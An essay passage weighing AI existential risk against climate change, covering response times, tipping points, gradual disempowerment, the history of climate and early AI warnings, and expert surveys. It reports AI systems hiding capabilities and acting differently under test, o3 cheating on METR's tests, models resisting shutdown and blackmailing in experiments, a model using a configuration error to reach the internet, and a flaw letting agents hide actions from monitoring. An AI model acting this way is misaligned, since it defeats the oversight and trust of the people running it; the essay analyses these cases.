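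METR's update of November 2026 partly supports him. Its researchers added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own account of the update, adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In the model, poorer measurement means later detection, which shortens T even if the abilities grow no faster.

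### Why slow warming can still outrun the response

Carbon dioxide builds up in the air. The IPCC estimated in 2013 that 15 to 40 percent of emissions will stay there for more than 1,000 years, depending on the total emitted. Halving emissions would therefore only slow the warming, so that reaching 4 °C would take roughly 185 years instead of 93. To stop the warming, people have to cut net carbon dioxide emissions to about zero, and even then the temperature would stay near its peak for centuries.

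The planet also keeps warming while governments respond. If they began now and cut emissions in a straight line to zero over 30 years, the rate of warming would fall steadily from today's level to zero, adding about 0.4 °C. Total warming would then be about 1.8 °C, close to the peak that UNEP expects on the best path still available. If governments waited until warming reached 3.6 °C to start the same cuts, it would rise to 4 °C and stay there.

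AI is easier to reverse than climate change in one respect, because a company can switch off a model that misbehaves. But researchers would still know how to train such models, and once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), nobody can recall all the copies.

The point of no return may also come long before the damage. A tipping point is a threshold past which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. Lenton and his co-authors reported in 2019 that the ice around West Antarctica's Amundsen Sea might already have passed one. If that ice collapses, it could destabilise the rest of the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea level by about 3 metres over centuries or millennia. They also cited models in which 1.5 °C of warming dooms the Greenland ice sheet, whose loss would add another 7 metres.

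If the tipping threshold is 1.5 °C, the 2025 warming level of 1.37 °C leaves about five years to prevent tipping. A 30-year response would take six times as long as that, even though hardly anyone would have noticed the damage yet. Lenton and his co-authors concluded that the time left to prevent tipping might already have shrunk towards zero.

Warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point at 1.4 °C of warming, according to the website for *The Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025). Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth's first climate tipping point* describes the most worrying change that could follow as a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries heat north through the Atlantic. By 2019 it had slowed by about 15 percent since the mid-twentieth century. A further slowdown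 could dry out the Amazon and disrupt the monsoons of West Africa and East Asia. The lost harvests would contribute to the famines and conflicts through which warming might lead to societal collapse.

The ice sheets are a much weaker case for extinction risk, because people could still influence what follows after the thresholds are crossed. At 1.5 °C of warming, the sea might take 10,000 years to rise about 10 metres. Above 2 °C, it could rise that much in less than 1,000 years, which is more than a metre a century. People would lose many of the largest cities, but they would have generations to move.

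Lenton and his co-authors worry more about one tipping point setting off another. They cite a study of 30 kinds of abrupt change in climate and ecosystems, which found links for 45 percent of the possible interactions. They argue that climate change is an existential threat to civilisation if a worldwide cascade can't be ruled out. Other scientists consider such a cascade highly speculative. Lenton and his co-authors reply, much as Ord does about AI, that a serious assessment has to consider an enormous and irreversible harm even when the evidence is limited.

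The other problem for the speed argument is that governments have had decades of warning about climate change and have used much of that time badly. Greenhouse gas emissions averaged a record 54.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year between 2015 and 2024, though Forster and colleagues find evidence that growth in carbon dioxide emissions is slowing. They also attribute the present rate of warming partly to cleaner air, so the rate would fall somewhat once the air stopped getting cleaner.

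Even this poor response has lowered projected warming. If warming continued at 0.27 °C a decade, it would reach about 3.4 °C by 2100, whereas UNEP projects 2.8 °C under current policies. Governments have lost the chance to stay below 1.5 °C but still have time to avoid 4 °C. The argument from speed therefore still holds for levels of warming that might threaten everyone, but it fails for much of the damage that concerns the critics most, such as the loss of reefs and low-lying islands.

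### Sudden takeover and slow accumulation

The example of ten doublings assumed that people could see the danger growing. Instruments can detect rising carbon dioxide, but an AI system might conceal its abilities or aims. Some models already behave differently when they recognise a test. If a system hid its aims until nobody could stop it, T would be zero however slowly its abilities had grown. This possibility is a better reason than the doubling time to think that AI leaves less room for correction.

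Some routes to an AI catastrophe are gradual. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the sudden, "decisive" kind with an "accumulative" kind, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In her illustration, set in 2040, fake images and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these alone would be an existential catastrophe. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

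*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route to disempowerment that doesn't require a final shock or an AI system that seeks power. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff and human decisions will lose to companies that don't. People then earn less, so they have less influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to shape the laws that might have restrained them.

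This could take decades, so T would be long. But economic growth might hide the loss, because people could become richer while their share of wealth and power shrank. Responding would also become harder as people lost the influence they needed to do it.

Suppose people lose all their influence at a steady pace over 50 years. With full influence they could reverse the trend in 10 years, with half their influence in 20, and so on. Because the response takes longer the later they begin, the last safe date to start is about year 28, when they still have nearly half their influence. If the response always took 10 years, they could safely wait until year 40.

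A problem with these scenarios is that they depend on AI progress continuing while society breaks down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both papers, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Training advanced AI takes chips, power stations, investors and customers. If mass unemployment or political disorder disrupted any of these, progress might slow and give people more time to respond. But it might not slow enough, particularly if governments protected the AI industry for military reasons.

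Some AI risks accumulate slowly, which complicates the ranking. As Kasirzadeh points out, Ord wrote that he was using "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event", so his 1 in 10 estimate for AI may leave out some of these slow routes. Including them would raise the total, but the argument that AI leaves less time to respond doesn't apply to them. Anyone who expects people to correct climate change because it is slow should expect them to correct slow AI risks too, unless people lose the influence they need to do so. The slow AI risks should also worry those who think the climate record proves that people ignore slow dangers, as climate change itself should.

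### An eleven-day pause

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 gives some evidence of how fast a developer can respond. One of the company's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found in its environments, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

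No government could cut emissions to zero in 11 days, so this supports the view that people can respond to AI much faster than to climate change. But OpenAI had a specific incident to react to, faults that its engineers could repair, and the authority to act alone. Holding back AI in general would require rival companies, and probably rival governments, to agree.

The repairs may have been incomplete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported the results of a trial review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not checked this.

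The pause also did little to slow the growth of AI. Even if every developer had stopped for those 11 days, the 40 months in the example would have grown by less than 1 percent. The pause was valuable because it made training safer, which could make a dangerous system less likely to escape at any given level of ability.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. METR was already examining Anthropic's internal data, and it published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own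 research, but was very unsure of that share. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report, saying it could help other developers.

October was too soon for Amodei's appeal to have had much effect. If AI is speeding up AI research, assuming a constant doubling time overestimates the time left. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40.

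Evaluation takes up some of the time left to respond. METR's review at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, about 11 weeks. If time horizons double every four months, the length of tasks the best models could handle would have grown by more than 50% during the review. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review.

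## What the history of climate warnings says about early AI warnings

Climate change was once a speculative risk too. In 1938, most experts rejected the idea that burning coal could warm the planet, and a critic could have dismissed it in much the same terms that critics now use about AI. Defenders of ranking AI risk above climate risk sometimes find this reassuring. How much it should reassure them depends on how the climate warnings gained their evidence and on what happened to other warnings that were once just as speculative.

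### Arrhenius and Callendar

By the 1890s physicists knew from laboratory measurements that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature*, calculated what this meant for the climate. He wanted to explain the ice ages. For each season and each ten degrees of latitude, he worked out how the temperature would change if the air held two-thirds as much carbon dioxide, or up to three times as much. Doubling it gave about 5 °C of warming near the equator and 6 °C at high latitudes. He also noticed that each equal ratio of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming:

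warming ≈ S × log₂(new concentration / old concentration)

where S is the climate sensitivity. Scientists still use this rule, though his value for S was well above the IPCC's present range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

Arrhenius's 1896 paper doesn't forecast industrial warming. It quotes his colleague Arvid Högbom, who calculated that burning a year's coal increased the carbon dioxide in the air by about a thousandth, and thought the weathering of rocks removed about as much. Arrhenius predicted warming from fossil fuels only in later work, and he expected it to be very slow. Archer and Pierrehumbert's *The Sky is Rising!* (2011), a commentary on the early papers, gives his estimate as 1,000 years for carbon dioxide to double. A review of the American Meteorological Society's *The Callendar Effect* gives it as 3,000 years for a rise of 50 percent. The two figures agree if only the second accounts for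 the oceans absorbing five-sixths of the gas. The concentration actually rose by about 42 percent between 1896 and 2025, from the 300 parts per million that Högbom assumed to 426.8. Arrhenius did not foresee how much coal and oil people would burn.

A reader in 1900 could reasonably have believed that carbon dioxide affects the climate and that industry would make little difference for centuries. Few scientists believed even that much. *The Discovery of Global Warming*, an extract in Scientific American from the historian Spencer Weart's book, describes the greenhouse theory as one of many speculations about climate change and "not the most plausible". Some physicists thought water vapour already absorbed the same radiation, so more carbon dioxide would have no effect. According to Weart's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*, researchers learned almost nothing of value about the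 subject for more than half a century after 1896.

Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, revived the theory in 1938, claiming that carbon dioxide was rising, that this should warm the planet, and that the warming had begun. He worked without a computer, using temperature records from 147 weather stations, and separated urban stations from rural ones to check whether growing cities had raised the readings. Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, compared his temperature results with a modern reconstruction and found a correlation of 0.81. Callendar calculated that carbon dioxide accounted for at least half of the warming he found, and that doubling it would add 2 °C.

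The meteorologist Sir George Simpson called the match Callendar found between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence", as Perkowitz (2021) recounts in *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change*. He added that a non-expert couldn't properly appreciate how the atmosphere's movement affects its absorption of radiation. Other reviewers doubted Callendar's physics and the old carbon dioxide measurements, or thought the warming might be a natural fluctuation. Most scientists found Callendar's case implausible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026).

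Callendar's critics were wrong about the carbon dioxide. Archer and Pierrehumbert note that his values are very close to those since measured in air trapped in ancient ice. But the critics were probably right about the warming, because the human influence didn't rise above natural variability until the 1970s. Callendar had a good theory, but the temperature rise he used to support it had several causes, including the end of a period of large volcanic eruptions. He also assumed that emissions would stay constant, so he expected carbon dioxide to rise much more slowly than it has. And he thought the warming would do good, by helping northern farmers and delaying the return of the "deadly glaciers". A cautious reader in 1938 had reason to take the theory seriously and to doubt that anyone had yet seen the effect.

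### From Keeling to the IPCC

In the 1950s, better measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation answered the main physical objection. In 1958 Charles Keeling began measuring the gas on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Rollins College reading notes on Weart's book give his first value as 315 parts per million, and 375 by 2002. The notes say he discovered "the possibility of global warming", not the warming itself. Within a few years nobody could reasonably deny that carbon dioxide was rising, but the warming was still an inference from physics, and world temperatures had been flat or falling since about 1940.

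President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers included carbon dioxide in a 1965 report on pollution. They expected about 25 percent more of it by 2000, enough to produce measurable changes in the climate. The warming might be from 0.6 to 4 °C, depending on how much water vapour changed. As a remedy, they suggested scattering reflective particles over the sea, and they did not mention burning less fuel. A careful reader could accept that some warming was likely and still not know whether it would matter.

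In 1979 the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the climate models. The meteorologist Jule Charney led a group of nine scientists, who relied mainly on models by Syukuro Manabe, which gave about 2 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and James Hansen, which gave about 4 °C. The group allowed half a degree of error on each side, which produced the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C that the IPCC was still using when Ord wrote his book. They also warned that the oceans could delay the warming for decades by absorbing heat, so the absence of visible warming was weak evidence against the theory. After that, a cautious reader should have expected substantial warming if emissions continued, even though nobody had clearly detected any.

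Hansen told the US Senate in June 1988 that he was 99 percent confident the recent warming was a real trend, and he blamed the greenhouse effect. Many of his colleagues thought he had gone beyond the evidence. The IPCC was more guarded in its first report, in 1990. It was certain that emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, and it projected about 0.3 °C of warming per decade if they continued unchecked. But it said the warming so far could be largely natural and that unequivocal detection was probably at least a decade away. It first reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995, 99 years after Arrhenius's paper.

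### How the projections turned out

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), checked old forecasts against what happened. Their main analysis covers 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, from fewer than 17 models because some models were run more than once with different assumptions. They compared each projection with five temperature records, from its publication to 2017 or to the last year it covered. They counted a projection as consistent with the observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between them included zero.

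Ten of the 17 passed. Of the seven that failed, four projected too much warming and three too little.

A climate model can fail this test because its physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than its authors assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues used radiative forcing, the change that human activity makes to the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. They calculated

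implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. This measures warming as it happens, before the oceans have caught up, so it is lower than climate sensitivity. On this test 14 of the 17 projections passed.

Hansen's 1988 projections show why the correction for forcing matters. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated the warming by about 54 percent, as his critics have often said. But it assumed that forcing would grow 27 percent faster than it did, mostly because it included too much methane and too much of the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21 percent, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison. The IPCC's 1990 projection was too warm for a similar reason, since it assumed that forcing would grow 55 percent faster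 than it did.

Correcting the forcing makes some models look worse. Several models from the 1970s projected the temperature well because two errors cancelled. They responded too strongly because they ignored the time the oceans take to warm, but their forcing was too weak because they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. The modelers still deserve credit for forecasting warming when many people thought the planet was cooling and a forecast that extended the recent trend would have been wrong.

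Exxon's own scientists reached much the same results. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes found 16 projections in the scientists' internal memos and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Using the same tests, they judged 10 of the 16 consistent with later temperatures, and 12 after correcting for forcing. The projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, in line with the academic ones. Exxon's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would first be detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2000, the company's chief executive was still writing publicly that the science was too uncertain for reasonable predictions.

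Two of these three authors have advised plaintiffs in lawsuits against oil companies, but the numbers come from Exxon's own documents, which other researchers can check. Exxon had a strong financial incentive to find a lower figure. Its results were not fully independent, since its scientists worked with academics and some of the projections came from other people's papers. The results still count against the idea that climate scientists produced the numbers their funders wanted.

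The successful climate predictions were about temperature. Arrhenius and Callendar were both too optimistic about how warming would affect people, and none of the projections covered extinction. This record gives good grounds to believe UNEP's projection of 2.8 °C of warming, but an estimate of how many people would survive it needs some other basis.

### What the early AI warnings predicted

In a 1951 lecture, when the world had only a handful of computers, the mathematician Alan Turing raised the possibility of machines taking control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control systems, warned in 1960 that people should be sure they really wanted the goals they gave to machines they couldn't easily stop. In 1965 Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person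 designs a still cleverer one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, developed these remarks into long arguments. The table lists some of their more specific claims.

| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: by about 2000, a computer will pass for human at least 30 percent of the time in five-minute typed conversations | Happened, about 25 years late |
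| Wiener, 1950: automation will soon cause unemployment worse than in the 1930s | Failed |
| Wiener, 1960: machines will pursue the goals they are given, even where these differ from what people want | Common, so far without catastrophe |
| Good, 1965: a machine that far surpasses every human intellectually will probably exist before 2001 | Failed |
| Good, 1965: such a machine will set off an intelligence explosion | Not yet testable |
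| Bostrom, 2014: at the recent rate of progress, a program might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade | Too slow: a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016 |
| Bostrom, 2014: an AI may behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong | Not yet testable in full; some models behave better when they recognise a test |
| Russell, 2019: a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off | Seen in staged experiments |
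| Turing, 1951: machines will at some stage take control | Not yet testable, and no date given |

The dates in early AI warnings were inaccurate. Wiener thought automatic factories would take ten to twenty years to arrive, but yearly unemployment in the United States stayed below 7 percent throughout the 1950s and 1960s. I. J. Good's date was off by at least a quarter of a century. AI enthusiasts did no better. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

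The early writers did better at describing how such machines might misbehave. Wiener wrote about such misbehaviour decades before a boat-racing agent went in circles to collect points. Bostrom added that an AI might understand what people meant and not care. That fairly describes OpenAI's o3, which cheated on METR's tests and then agreed that its users wouldn't want this. Good also expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, and today's leading systems are very large neural networks.

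These successes are weaker evidence than the climate ones. A projection of 0.2 °C per decade could easily have been wrong, so its accuracy is impressive. The prediction that "machines will sometimes do what we asked rather than what we wanted" was much more likely to come true. Folk tales about badly worded wishes make the same point, and Wiener used one of them. Someone who thought AI would never threaten anyone could also have predicted the boat race. Russell's argument about the off switch makes a riskier prediction, because ordinary software doesn't resist replacement, but the experiments that support it put the model in a contrived situation.

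The central claims are also the ones nobody has tested. Turing's forecast of machine control has no date, so it can't be proved wrong. It may still be true, but he can't get credit for accuracy until it passes a test it could have failed.

### Warnings that failed

The comparison so far is seriously flawed because it starts from a warning that came true. People remember Callendar because he was right about carbon dioxide. A fair comparison has to include warnings that sounded just as urgent but did not come true.

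Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) is the standard example of a failed warning. Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade killed a few million. New varieties of wheat were already spreading when the book came out, and India's wheat harvest more than doubled between 1965 and 1972. Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, later said it had been, if anything, too optimistic about the future, which makes it hard to see what evidence they would have counted against it.

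The population was growing about as fast as Ehrlich said, and it has since more than doubled. His mistake was to predict mass death from this well-measured growth without accounting for what farmers and plant breeders would do. Anyone who predicts the collapse of civilisation from measured warming, or a takeover from rapid progress in AI, should worry about making the same mistake, because both predictions require a forecast of how people will respond.

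Climate science had its own failure. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider warned that a fourfold increase in dust and other fine particles in the air might be enough to start an ice age. Their model also predicted far too little warming from carbon dioxide. Its temperature score in Hausfather's study is the lowest, at 0.19 compared with an average of 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Schneider corrected the error within a few years and became one of the best-known voices on global warming.

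A closer parallel to AI comes from genetic engineering. In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that moved genes between organisms, because a new microbe might escape and cause disease or cancer. Like many AI researchers today, they were warning about their own invention and had no case of harm to show. Scientists agreed on safety rules in 1975, then relaxed most of them over the following years as the feared harm did not appear. No epidemic is known to have come from those experiments, though the precautions may have helped at first. Warnings are generally hard to judge for this reason, since a correct one can look like a false alarm if people act on it.

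Suppose there have been 100 warnings of unprecedented disasters, all of which began as speculation, and 10 were correct. Learning that a warning is speculative then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance that it is correct stays at 10 percent. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss AI risk because it is speculative, or to think the story of Callendar makes it more believable.

Correct warnings differ from false ones in how they do afterwards. Suppose 10 of 100 warnings are correct, and that 80 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the false ones pass some early test. Then 8 correct and 18 false warnings pass, so a warning that has passed is correct about 31 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody has compiled a complete list of past warnings to draw real ones from, but they give a fair idea of how much passing one test should raise our confidence in a warning.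 Climate forecasters passed many tests over many decades, and several were hard.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Arrhenius started with a physical effect that other people had measured and estimated how much warming each doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration would cause. A critic who thought his figure too high could redo the calculation. Turing, Wiener and Good argued from the nature of goals and intelligence, and their work gave no way to calculate the probability of disaster from a machine's ability. This difference is the best reason for treating the early AI warnings as weaker than the early climate ones, even though both were speculative.

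Measuring the mechanism didn't settle the question quickly, though. Experts had the essentials of the greenhouse theory in 1896, but for half a century most of them rejected it on technical grounds that turned out to be mistaken. Simpson's remark about non-experts is a reminder that experts can be wrong when they confidently dismiss an outsider. That doesn't mean such dismissals are usually wrong, and Callendar's critics had the better argument on one point, the cause of the warming up to 1938.

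The carbon dioxide that Tyndall studied is the same substance that warms the planet now, so a measurement from 1860 is still valid. AI models change every few months, and researchers may learn little about the systems of 2030 from an experiment on a 2025 model, particularly if the later systems are trained differently. But AI researchers can repeat an experiment hundreds of times and change one condition at a time, while climate scientists have only one planet to study. Revelle and Suess wrote in 1957 that humanity was carrying out a "large scale geophysical experiment" that nobody could reproduce.

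If today's AI evidence resembles any stage of the climate story, it is probably Callendar's. His theory later proved sound, but the observation that fitted it mostly had other causes. The results of the blackmail experiments might likewise have another cause, if the models were reproducing a familiar plot rather than protecting themselves. Unlike Callendar's theory, the theory behind the AI warnings might also turn out to be wrong.

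Keeling measured one relevant quantity, atmospheric carbon dioxide, in the same way year after year until the trend was beyond dispute. The closest equivalent in AI is METR's time horizons, but those don't measure whether models would turn against people. A similar record of how often models deceive or resist their operators would be more useful. It would also be harder to keep than Keeling's, because models, unlike carbon dioxide, can behave differently when they are being measured.

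## Whose estimates deserve deference

A reader who can't judge all these arguments can adopt the experts' answer, as most people do about vaccines and bridges. This is possible for AI because researchers have asked thousands of specialists how likely AI is to destroy humanity. The best-known surveys of climate scientists instead ask how warm the planet will get.

### What AI experts and forecasters answered

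The most elaborate attempt to collect such estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants: 89 superforecasters, who had a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons and nine in climate. Participants worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for good forecasts. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

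Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Only 29 AI experts answered that question. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12 percent among AI experts and 2.13 percent among superforecasters. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4 percent) but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction (0.074 percent). Even within one group, the ranking of hazards depends on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction.

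The tournament's published risk estimates can't be used to rank AI against climate change, because they cover AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroids, but not man-made warming. When a reader of the institute's announcement asked where warming would rank, another reader linked to the 80,000 Hours profile of climate change but gave no number.

The total is only weak evidence of how superforecasters rate climate risk. Their median estimate for extinction from all causes is 1 percent, and their medians for the listed causes add up to about 0.47 percent. If climate change accounted for the rest, it would be a greater extinction risk than AI. But the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three forecasters each give a different hazard a 1 percent chance of ending humanity and the other two hazards no chance. The median for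 every hazard is then zero, although all three forecasters put the total at 1 percent.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that months of argument did not materially change either group's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since no one would be proved wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

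In a smaller study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned experts put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent, which is slightly above Ord's figure for climate change.

Surveys reach far more people than tournaments, but each person spends minutes rather than months on the questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent and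 their mean was 16.2 percent. The question is closer to Ord's existential catastrophe than to the tournament's extinction, so the 5 percent is not directly comparable to the tournament's 3 percent.

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian press account, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports 1,580 usable responses, with a median of 10 percent on the same question and a mean of 18.3 percent. The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about an eighth, so the change was probably smaller than the median makes it look. People like to answer in round numbers, and across the three versions of the question 51 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more, so the median only just reached 10 percent.

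The newest figures come from a standing panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their estimates for catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, but the survey didn't ask about extinction. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert gives an AI catastrophe a 2 percent chance by 2100. If it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the chance is 10 percent, compared with 15 percent for a catastrophe from any cause. The institute also calculated how much of the total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30 percent with slow progress, so in the slow case these experts attribute most of the risk to other causes. The published results again don't separate out climate.

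Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs instead of their probability estimates. Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool without goals of its own that people could always switch off, while others saw future systems as agents that would develop a drive to preserve themselves. The split was less clean than this suggests, because 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

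### What climate scientists have been asked

Seth Wynes and colleagues surveyed 211 authors of IPCC reports for a study published in 2024. The median author expected 2.7 °C of warming. Most doubted that governments would keep to the Paris limits, but they were more hopeful that carbon dioxide emissions would reach net zero in the second half of the century. Authors with extreme views overestimated how much their colleagues agreed with them. Karger and colleagues found the same mistake among the people most worried about AI.

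In 2024, the Guardian surveyed senior IPCC authors and editors, and 380 of the 843 it contacted replied. Nearly 80 percent expected at least 2.5 °C of warming, and only 6 percent thought the world would stay below 1.5 °C. Many also described a future of famine, conflict and mass migration. Climate change might indirectly cause extinction through these harms, but the newspaper did not ask how likely that was.

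In 2010 Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues published long face-to-face interviews with 14 leading climate scientists, who gave full probability distributions for several paths of greenhouse warming. On the highest path, radiative forcing levelled off in 2200 at 7 watts per square metre, nearly twice the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Thirteen of the 14 thought this path had at least a 50% chance of pushing the climate into a different basic state or committing it to one. That is frightening, but we can't infer from it how many people would survive the change.

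| Question | Sample | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 29 AI experts | 2022 | Median 3% |
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Median 0.38% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Median 5% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | AI researchers, from a survey of 1,580 | December 2024 | Median 10% |
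| Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 111 AI experts | 2025 | 77% agree |
| Chance that AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Expected warming | 211 IPCC authors | 2024 | Median 2.7 °C |
| Expected warming by 2100 | 380 IPCC authors and editors | 2024 | Nearly 80% say at least 2.5 °C |
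| Chance that very strong forcing shifts the climate into a different basic state | 14 climate scientists | 2010 | 13 of 14 say at least 50% |

None of the climate rows contains a probability of extinction, so anyone who wants to defer to climate scientists about the size of the threat to humanity has no estimate to defer to. The figures usually used instead come from Ord and Halstead, who are not climate scientists. The scientific consensus supports critics of the ranking on warming and damage, but they sometimes write as though it also supported them on extinction. Climate scientists may well think Ord's estimate is far too low, or they may think it is too high. Adding one question to a survey of them could show which.

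### Extinction is nobody's field

A survey like that still wouldn't show how much weight the answers deserve. AI researchers mostly build AI, and neither they nor climate scientists get much practice at judging whether a disaster would kill everyone.

In their written arguments, the tournament's teams disagreed partly about AI itself, including whether progress would continue and whether systems would try to avoid being shut down. But they also disagreed about whether an AI could kill everyone. Sceptics argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little from hunting them down. Their opponents mentioned engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. People who train language models know no more about remote villages or the spread of disease than other well-read people. Epidemiologists and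 military planners know more, and analysts at RAND did the closest study of whether an AI could cause human extinction.

Expertise on climate risk is divided in the same way. A climatologist's opinion should count for a great deal on how hot 2100 will be, for something on how harvests will respond, and for very little on whether hungry states will go to war or whether survivors will rebuild. It is therefore sensible to defer on each step to the people who study it. This works well for the early steps, at least for climate change. But almost no profession studies the last step, from global catastrophe to human extinction, for either hazard.

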